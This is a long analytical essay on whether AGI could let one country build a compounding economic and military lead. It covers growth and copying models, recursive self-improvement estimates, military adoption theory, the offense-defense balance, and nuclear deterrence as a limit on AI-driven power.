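In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. If a leader and a follower both grow at rate g, their outputs after t years are L₀eᵍᵗ and F₀eᵍᵗ, so the ratio between them stays constant. A leader with twice the follower's output will still have twice as much in a century.

Forethought argues that AGI could change this because a country could turn its output into more labor by building chips and robots. Their work would add to output, which the country could use to build more of them, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. A simple model is dY/dt = kY², where Y is output and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a percentage growth rate of kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at time zero.

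If k is 0.05 a year, an economy of size 1 grows at first by 5% a year, and one of size 0.5 by 2.5%. After ten years their sizes are 2 and 0.67, and after fifteen they are 4 and 0.8. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 3 to 5, although both follow the same equation and neither has harmed the other.

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe the period before some limit slows growth. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

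Now suppose the follower can copy the leader. Each year it gains a tenth of the remaining gap on top of its own growth, so dF/dt = kF² + c(L − F), with c = 0.1.

| Year | Leader | Follower without copying | Ratio | Follower with copying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.85 | 1.4 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 21 | 9.6 | 2.1 |

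Copying at first cuts the leader's advantage from twice the follower's output to about 1.4 times, but the advantage later grows again because the speed of copying is fixed while growth keeps accelerating. In this model, the ratio falls while c is larger than kF, the growth rate the follower would manage alone, and rises once c is smaller. The turning point comes shortly before year 13, when the follower's own growth reaches 10% a year. But AI might also speed up copying, for example by taking apart a rival's products and working out how to make them. If c always stayed above kF, the ratio would keep falling.

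*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar equation to calculate how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which adds speed in proportion to the remaining gap. If copying initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lead. The paper assumes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months, both from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

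With a six-month lead, these numbers imply that u is about 3.9, so copying supplies almost four-fifths of the follower's speed when the leader stops. The share would be 58% with an eight-month lead and 94% with a four-month one. Nobody has measured the share directly, but if these estimates are even roughly right, a leader that managed to cut off copying would greatly slow its rival.

Countries that trade freely grow partly as one economy, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

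Forethought thinks that the United States could come to produce more than half of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot itself rise eightfold. The multiple presumably applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the United States 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

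### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Many AI researchers take the first premise seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

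The most careful attempt to measure the feedback is that of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback at all and others only for full automation. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stayed the same. Their answer depends on three quantities, each of which says by what percentage one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

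- how much training efficiency improves with more research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much AI capability improves with greater training efficiency, which they put at about 6.5
- how much effective research effort increases with AI capability, which is the least certain

The acceleration sustains itself if the three values multiply to more than 1. Given the first two, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, must make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

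Even at 9%, feedback would raise the total gain to about 2.4 times the original. The product is then about 0.6, so an initial improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one about 0.35 times as large, and so on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the boundary with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. A laboratory's number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed faster progress.

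The 15% threshold is uncertain, so the 9% estimate may not fall short of it. Cunningham and colleagues get a return to research of 1 by assuming that training efficiency and research effort both tripled every year. One of the estimates they list is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

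METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose in a note about the paper. The two authors write in the note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI does much more of the work at AI companies than it used to, according to figures the companies report themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from people writing code by hand to agents sometimes writing entire files. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. It also reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026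 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces.

Code and spending are inputs to research, so an engineer who merges eight times as many lines doesn't necessarily discover eight times as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite smaller self-reported gains in productivity, about fourfold at Anthropic and between 1.4-fold and twofold in METR's survey of technical workers.

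METR also tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions when they started from the March 2026 record, The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. But METR estimated that human contestants needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of speedup. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a speedup of only about 4%, so the models' small contributions may not be far below the human level.

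*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. If agents continue to solve only the easier problems, they will speed up research for a while and then leave the hard problems to people.

### Shortages of computing power, machines and useful skills

Automated researchers still need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its products and the rest went into experiments. If a laboratory suddenly had ten times as many researchers, they would have to share the same chips. Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of a process. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, cutting one step's use to zero would only double overall efficiency.

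A shortage of chips might not help the follower, however. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how good its AI is, because chips running capable agents would turn "capital into labor". If chips are scarce, the state with more of them keeps an advantage, even though both sides move more slowly.

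The second premise could fail even if the first holds. AI might improve rapidly at writing algorithms, mathematics and other work whose results are easy to check, without getting much better at running a hospital or a building site. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The leading country would have extraordinary AI researchers but a fairly ordinary economy, and its economic output would do little to increase its computing power. The earlier evidence on slow adoption also supports this possibility.

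Factories and machines also take time to build. Forethought gives the example of an AI company that owns $1 trillion of equipment and tries to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. To do so in nine months, the company would have to double its equipment every month. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. At that rate, overtaking the world would take almost nine years, which would give rivals time to copy the company. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of AI progress comes first.

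### What happens when feedback and copying compete

The RAND model mentioned earlier, from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), combines several of these forces. It tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in technology, use of AI and hardware. In the model, copying and other pressures shrink the gaps, while feedback widens them.

Sytsma finds that a lead can grow even if AI never does AI research. Wider use of AI may produce lessons that improve the technology, and better technology may encourage wider use. If these effects have strengths β and ρ, the technology and usage gaps widen when β × ρ is larger than the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. If each gap would close by about 20% a year, it is enough for β and ρ to each exceed 0.2. This assumes there is enough hardware to run the AI, but if hardware is short, the leader can still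 pull ahead by spending its extra income on more of it.

In 4,000 simulated runs, about half ended with the leader's income at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. Only about a fifth converged. Sytsma warns that these are not forecasts, and the high share of hundredfold gaps largely reflects the ranges he chose. He let a technology gap change on its own by anything from −30% to +50% a year, which built self-reinforcing AI research into about five-eighths of the runs. Those roughly 2,500 runs produced 1,942 of the hundredfold gaps, while the other 1,500 or so produced 82.

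The top of that range also requires assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software research survives copying. Sytsma notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but would eventually stop growing. So we can't use the simulations to predict whether feedback will outweigh copying, but they do show what we would have to measure.

### How large the lead is, and who can keep it

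*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes what it calls the "durable lead assumption" in American AI policy. It cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap also fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

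These figures are good evidence that a lead could shrink quickly in 2024, but poor evidence about late 2026, because developers in both countries have released several generations of models since then. The leading models were also close to full marks on both tests by the end of 2024, so their scores would be close even if one model were much better at harder work. The four-to-eight-month lead in *Agreements Have a Clock* is more recent, but it describes a generic leader and follower, not a measured gap between the United States and China.

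*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was raising money, so it had a reason to make the market sound winner-takes-all. The prediction is about later generations of models, so it remains open.

Followers can copy a leader in several ways. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through problems step by step, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time per answer. Forethought thinks that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay for. And some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, copied and improved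 on American training techniques to make its R1 model, then published the weights. Rivals everywhere could then build on R1.

Even if a company does not publish its work, spies can steal it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research that found current cybersecurity could not prevent a capable state from stealing a model. It also argues that additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A state that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it.

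Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious problem. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says that China has a clear path to becoming competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security. His argument doesn't imply that a lead would last without such improvements.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrecy will become much easier after AI takes over the research. The commenter expects that no employee will know the important secrets, rivals will have no human researchers to recruit as spies, and the leader's systems will be better at stopping cyberattacks. This could happen, but it requires AI systems that never leak information themselves. The leader would also have to reach that stage before anyone stole the systems it used to get there.

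Commercial interests may be harder to control than spies. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American system might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots there. To stop this, the United States would have to forbid profitable sales and accept lower output in exchange for a larger share of the world's total. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. It thinks an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports is the most likely to try.

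A lead that large might still be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of useful technology to discover and others would catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a state with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

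### The difference from older theories

In Gilpin's account of rise and decline, technology spreads from the leader to other countries and the leader's advantage fades. According to the compounding argument, the leader instead grows faster because it is ahead. This argument comes mostly from outside international relations. Rendall and colleagues observe that scholars in the field have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI, which works only in specific areas.

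The lead also grows at different speeds under the two approaches. If one economy steadily grows three percentage points faster than another, the ratio between them doubles about every 23 years. In the example without copying, the ratio takes 13 years to double from 2 to 4, less than four more years to reach 8, and another year and a half to reach 16. The value of k is invented, and changing it would change the dates, but the intervals would still shorten. A government that judged the danger by the first ten years would therefore badly underestimate it over the next ten.

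Some economic leads have lasted and grown. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Britain's output per head at about five times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times today. That widening took two centuries, and Mali was never a serious industrial competitor. The United States and Germany, which were serious competitors, both caught up with Britain in total output before the First World War. For a lead in AI to keep growing, the leader would have to outpace China or the United States, the countries with the most engineers, money and spies to devote to copying its work.

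## Turning AI into military power

A growing lead in AI makes a state stronger militarily only if its armed forces learn to use it, and armed forces have often been bad at learning to use new technology. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and at first valued carriers mainly for aircraft that could spot for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned carriers into floating airfields whose aircraft could sink a fleet on their own.

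### Money and organization

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. A navy that buys a carrier has adopted carrier warfare only when it can launch, recover and coordinate aircraft well enough to fight with them.

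The financial requirement, which Horowitz calls financial intensity, depends mostly on the cost of each unit and is lower when civilian industry makes the same technology. Organizational capital is a military's capacity to change. According to *Book Review*, a critical assessment of the theory in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz looks for three signs of it: whether a military defines its main task broadly, how much it spends on experiments, and how recently a lost war or a change of regime disrupted it.

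Expensive innovations tend to preserve the ranking of states because only the strongest can afford them, while cheap ones threaten the states at the top. Innovations that require a lot of organizational change spread slowly, so the first state to master one keeps its advantage for longer. The leading power may fail to master it, since it has the most invested in the old way of fighting. Horowitz chose four cases that differ in how much money and how much organizational change they required.

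| Innovation | Cost | Organizational change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few navies mastered it |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The gap between major powers and other states widened |
| Battleship fleets | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Some new groups adopted it, while several successful older ones did not |

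The carrier case fits the theory well. According to Al Jundi's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Soviet Union tried for decades to match American carriers and failed, even though it had money and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience. Most countries never tried. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, they preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten a carrier at much lower cost. The battleship case shows how an innovation can hurt the leader. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most of them.

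The theory is weaker when an analyst has to judge organizational capital in advance. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz never defines the term precisely, which invites circular reasoning. An analyst could conclude that a navy failed to master carriers because it lacked organizational capital, and cite the failure as evidence. A forecast about AI would have the same problem. By Horowitz's measure of age, China's military dates from the 1949 revolution, but the age of the American military depends on whether Vietnam counts as a major war that the United States lost.

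Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response*, dispute Horowitz's largest statistical test, which covers 233 terrorist groups. They point out that he calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, possibly because their members already wanted to use the tactic. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how much each group stood to gain from suicide bombing, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. They still accept that organizational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general, including drone warfare.

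### What the theory implies for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to narrow AI, which he treated as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. This makes the theory harder to apply, because each military use has its own cost and requires its own changes.

He described two possible futures. If military AI resembles commercial AI, companies will spread it to many states around the world, and no leader will stay ahead for long. Armies with systems of similar quality may then compete by fielding more of them. But the most important military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle while an enemy tries to deceive it, may have no civilian equivalent. Those would be much harder to copy, and the competition would be mainly among the United States, China and Russia.

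Horowitz expected militaries to adopt AI most easily where it did not threaten existing careers. Project Maven, an American program to analyze drone video automatically, threatened nobody's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, might have replaced some pilots, and the US military did not fund its production. He warned that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's mistake of inventing a technology and then using it less well than a rival.

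His later work leans toward the first future. In *Battles of Precise Mass*, a 2024 essay written after two years at the Pentagon, Horowitz argued that cheap computing, commercial parts and AI now let many states and armed groups field accurate weapons in large numbers. In 2018 he had set AGI aside as outside his subject and doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to make its lead permanent. He has since given AGI more attention. In 2025 he co-edited Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, whose contributors disagree about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

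The war in Ukraine supports much of this. Both sides build huge numbers of drones, largely from commercial components, and Ukraine has held off a richer opponent partly by using them well. In 2024, Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. Russia set up its own the following year, which suggests that a military under enough pressure can copy even an organizational change quickly.

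Any advantage from a particular drone tends to be short-lived. Alex Weisiger's essay for Perry World House describes how both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Engineers then countered jamming with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, and with software that can keep a drone on course after it loses its radio signal. Weisiger concludes that a military using AGI would also need constant supplies of new equipment, because the enemy would mainly target its best systems. Its manufacturing capacity would then limit its advantage as much as the AGI's intelligence would.

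A very successful attack can also have little effect on the wider war. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and attacked several air bases. Ukraine's security service said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Either result is remarkable for such cheap weapons, but the front line hardly moved.

In 2018, Horowitz assumed that training an algorithm would take expensive hardware but running it would take little. This is still true of software that recognizes vehicles from a drone, but much less true of AI agents that plan operations or write code, since a military that wanted millions of them would need a great many chips. Cheap drones may therefore help weaker states while AI agents help the strongest.

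### Why the best weapons are hard to copy

Cheap drones are easy to copy, but the most advanced weapons are not. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build ships comparable to the British battleship *Dreadnought*. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive spying and access to a globalized economy.

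Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts, and changing one can cause problems in many others. Engineers learn to prevent these problems through years of testing and failure, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint. Civilian industry was also more useful to Germany than it is to China, because building good merchant ships and steelworks taught many of the skills needed to build a battleship, while making good cars and phones doesn't teach a country how to build a stealth fighter's engine.

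The difficulty of copying military technology limits what a state could gain by stealing an AI model. A system that uses the model to coordinate aircraft, satellites and missiles also depends on secret test data, secure communications and people who know how to fix the system. Horowitz notes, however, that stealth has been harder to copy than most military technologies of the past few centuries, so the example of stealth may make military AI look harder to copy than it is.

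AI could eventually weaken the argument by doing the engineering. It could run simulations, look for incompatible parts and explain why a test failed. This would help most with problems that simulations model accurately. An AI would still need results from real engines to learn how they fail, and the leading state would be the one with those results.

### Cheap prediction and human judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that even a military with good AI may lack what it needs to use it. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier, where prediction means using known data to fill in missing information. When something becomes easier to get, people want more of whatever they use with it, so good data and good judgment become more valuable.

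Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" to mean deciding what outcomes are worth. Suppose an AI system estimates an 80% chance that a truck is carrying missiles. A commander values destroying the missiles at 10 and counts hitting a civilian truck as a loss of 30. The expected value of firing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the commander should fire. If the loss were 50, the expected value would be −2 and the commander should hold fire. The prediction is the same in both cases, and making it more accurate would not settle how large a loss to assign to hitting a civilian truck.

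Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that automation works best where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, as in scheduling maintenance. If the data are good but the aim is disputed, people and machines should work together. If the aim is clear but the data are poor, commanders may automate too early. Decisions about whether to start or end a war usually have poor data and disputed aims, so people should make them. An enemy will also try to corrupt the data and confuse the people.

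Reports from Gaza suggest that militaries may not supply the additional human judgment that AI requires. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing intelligence officers, reported that reviewers sometimes spent only about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify targets in this way and described the system as a database that helps analysts. If the report is right, automated prediction gave people many more cases to judge, and the military responded by having them judge each one less carefully.

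Part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is weaker for AI that acts more autonomously. Their argument was mainly about AI that classifies and forecasts, but an AI agent can take a broad instruction, work out intermediate goals and decide which matters most. Officers below the top level spend much of their time on this kind of judgment. If an agent did it well, a military would need far fewer people to get the same number of good decisions. Someone would still have to decide how many casualties to accept to take a hill, but a few people could set such limits for a whole army.

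The argument about data is stronger, because an enemy changes its behavior once it learns what the machine predicts. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two equally good roads and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker that must commit to a road without seeing the result will meet the defender half the time, no matter how intelligent it is. Weisiger makes this point about competition in general and adds that an early military AGI would probably have blind spots that an opponent could find. Germany's deception before invading France in 1940 was brilliant, but the invasion could have ended with the German army encircled, and a better planner might have recommended the same gamble and still lost.

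### Whether AI favors attack or defense

If two rivals adopt AI equally well, neither gains on the other, but attacking could still become easier. The offense-defense balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The classic account is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

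| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell the postures apart | Most dangerous: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and striking first pays | A security dilemma exists, but states can often protect themselves without threatening others much |
| States can tell the postures apart | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show their intentions and get warning of an attack | Safest: states can choose defensive forces and rely on them |

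Offensive and defensive uses of AI are probably hard to tell apart. The same program can find software flaws to fix or to exploit, and the same drone can guard a border or attack across it. Perry World House's 2025 collection includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. That might help with arms control, but it would not separate offensive from defensive military uses.

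Some scholars doubt that the bottom row would be much safer. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) explains that offensive realists, who believe states seek power whenever they can, see little hope of inferring a state's intentions from its forces, because an aggressor has good reason to hide its intentions.

An advantage for attack may not always make states worse off either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is much easier. When attack is much easier, wars are likely but tend to be short and inexpensive. They do worst in between, because they have to spend heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. If AI gradually shifted the advantage from defense to attack, states could be worst off partway through.

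### How the balance changes with scale

AI could change the balance between attack and defense simply by giving both sides more of what they already have, such as drones or people looking for software flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attacker and defender increase their investments together. In two simple models, the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

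Their first model is a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only so many soldiers can fight usefully in one place. Suppose that the border has ten points, each with room for 10,000 soldiers from each side, and that the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
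|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

With 10,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker sends everyone to one point, loses 2,000 and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 on each side, it can break through at two points. As both armies grow beyond that, the defender's line thickens everywhere, and the attacker can no longer fit enough soldiers at one point to break through. With 50,000 on each side, the attack fails at every point.

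Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender that fully covers a point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, but fail if it is stopped at every point.

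Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors packed too closely around a ship would get in each other's way. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is 80%, Q is 50%, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, then 100 missiles produce two hits on average and 1,000 produce twenty. The defender stops the same percentage of missiles in both cases, but a ship that survives two hits might not survive twenty.

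Drone swarms could follow either pattern. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around whatever they are protecting. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Until defenders could do this, larger swarms on both sides would probably favor the attacker.

### When both sides search for the same flaws

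Their second model concerns zero days, which are software vulnerabilities that the developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds D. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is 1 − D/N, so the attacker can expect to have A × (1 − D/N) zero days.

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine zero days, because the defender has probably found only one of the same ten. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. The number of zero days peaks when the defender has found half the flaws. If the defender puts in twice as much effort as the attacker, the peak still comes at that point but is only 12.5.

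The defender could benefit further if both sides use the same AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by each side's highly optimized tools may overlap more than those found by each side's human experts. In the extreme case, both sides' tools find flaws in the same order, and an attacker that searches no harder than the defender gets no zero days.

The model also leaves out two things that help the attacker. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers add them all the time, and AI now lets them write code much faster. It also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it, but hospitals and power companies may take months to install a fix. A defender with an excellent AI could therefore find most flaws and still be vulnerable.

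Official tests show that AI has become much better at this work. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. Developers have released stronger models since. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists found 54 flaws planted by the organizers, repaired 43 of those, and found another 18 that nobody had planted.

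The British results show how much one attacker or defender can do with AI. They can't show whether a country's software is before or after the peak, because that depends on how many flaws remain. DARPA's contest is more encouraging for defenders, since the systems repaired about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found, though the owners of real systems also have to install repairs.

### Measuring the balance in advance

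Critics have long argued that offense-defense theory is of little use because nobody can agree on what the balance is or measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond by defining the balance as the amount an attacker would have to spend to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on its forces. A ratio of three to one would mean that the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender.

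Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio may depend on how much the defender spends. Suppose the attacker in the invasion example needs to get 10,000 soldiers through. Against 10,000 defenders, it needs 14,000 soldiers, or 1.4 times as many. Against 20,000 defenders, it needs 0.9 times as many, and against 50,000, no number is enough. A forecast that "AI favors attack" therefore has to specify the kind of attack and the size of the forces.

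The works discussed above give three different explanations for Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Horowitz argues that Germany had a better concept for using the tanks, radios and aircraft that both sides possessed. Garfinkel and Dafoe emphasize the gap in France's border fortifications, which more money might have closed. Weisiger stresses a risky deception. All three explanations may be partly right, but they imply different estimates of how easy attack was in 1940, so even hindsight does not always settle that question.

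Software may be easier to measure than land warfare, because analysts can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two searches. If two independent teams each find 50 flaws and have five in common, the total is probably about 500 (50 × 50 ÷ 5), so each team has found only a tenth. If they have 40 in common, the total is about 63, and each has found about four-fifths. This works only if the searches are independent. Two teams using the same AI would find many of the same flaws and conclude that few remained, but they would probably miss flaws that a different AI could find.

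Secret attacks on software could also make it even harder for governments to tell who is ahead in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing its rival had already broken into its networks. Both governments might then expect to win.

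## Nuclear deterrence as a limit on AI-driven power

A state with the best drones, software and factories would still risk losing its own cities if it invaded a nuclear power. If this remains true after AGI arrives, nuclear weapons will limit what a lead in AI can achieve, however large the lead becomes. A forecast that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else is therefore correct only if AI enables that state to disarm its nuclear rivals, or at least to convince them that it could.

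### What nuclear weapons changed

The theory of the nuclear revolution starts from the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If two states have this ability, neither can win an all-out war, because the loser can still destroy the winner's society. Robert Jervis set out the theory most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Talmadge, Narang and colleagues, in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, describe the theory as the mainstream view among international relations scholars.

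The political scientist James Fearon defends the theory in a chapter of Perry World House's 2025 collection on AGI. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons mattered less because of their power than because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if the stronger side cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can win.

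North Korea is the standard example of a weak state deterring a much richer one with nuclear weapons. It has about 7% of the population of the United States, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it. Yet the United States has neither invaded North Korea nor persuaded it to stop building nuclear weapons. By the same logic, if AI multiplied American output by ten, the United States would still be unable to invade Russia or China.

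Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. They conclude that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but might lose the ability to project power elsewhere, for example in the South China Sea, which would still be a large power shift.

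Disputes in the middle are harder to predict. According to the theory, the defender of the status quo should care more and therefore prevail. But *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books that criticize the theory, notes that it is often unclear which side is the defender. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing and Washington could each think they were defending the status quo.

### What the theory takes for granted

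The theory needs three things to be true:

- Enough weapons survive a first strike, and get through the attacker's defenses, to do unacceptable damage.
- Someone can still order the surviving forces to fire, or has arranged for them to fire without an order.
- The attacker's leaders value their own cities more than whatever they could gain by attacking.

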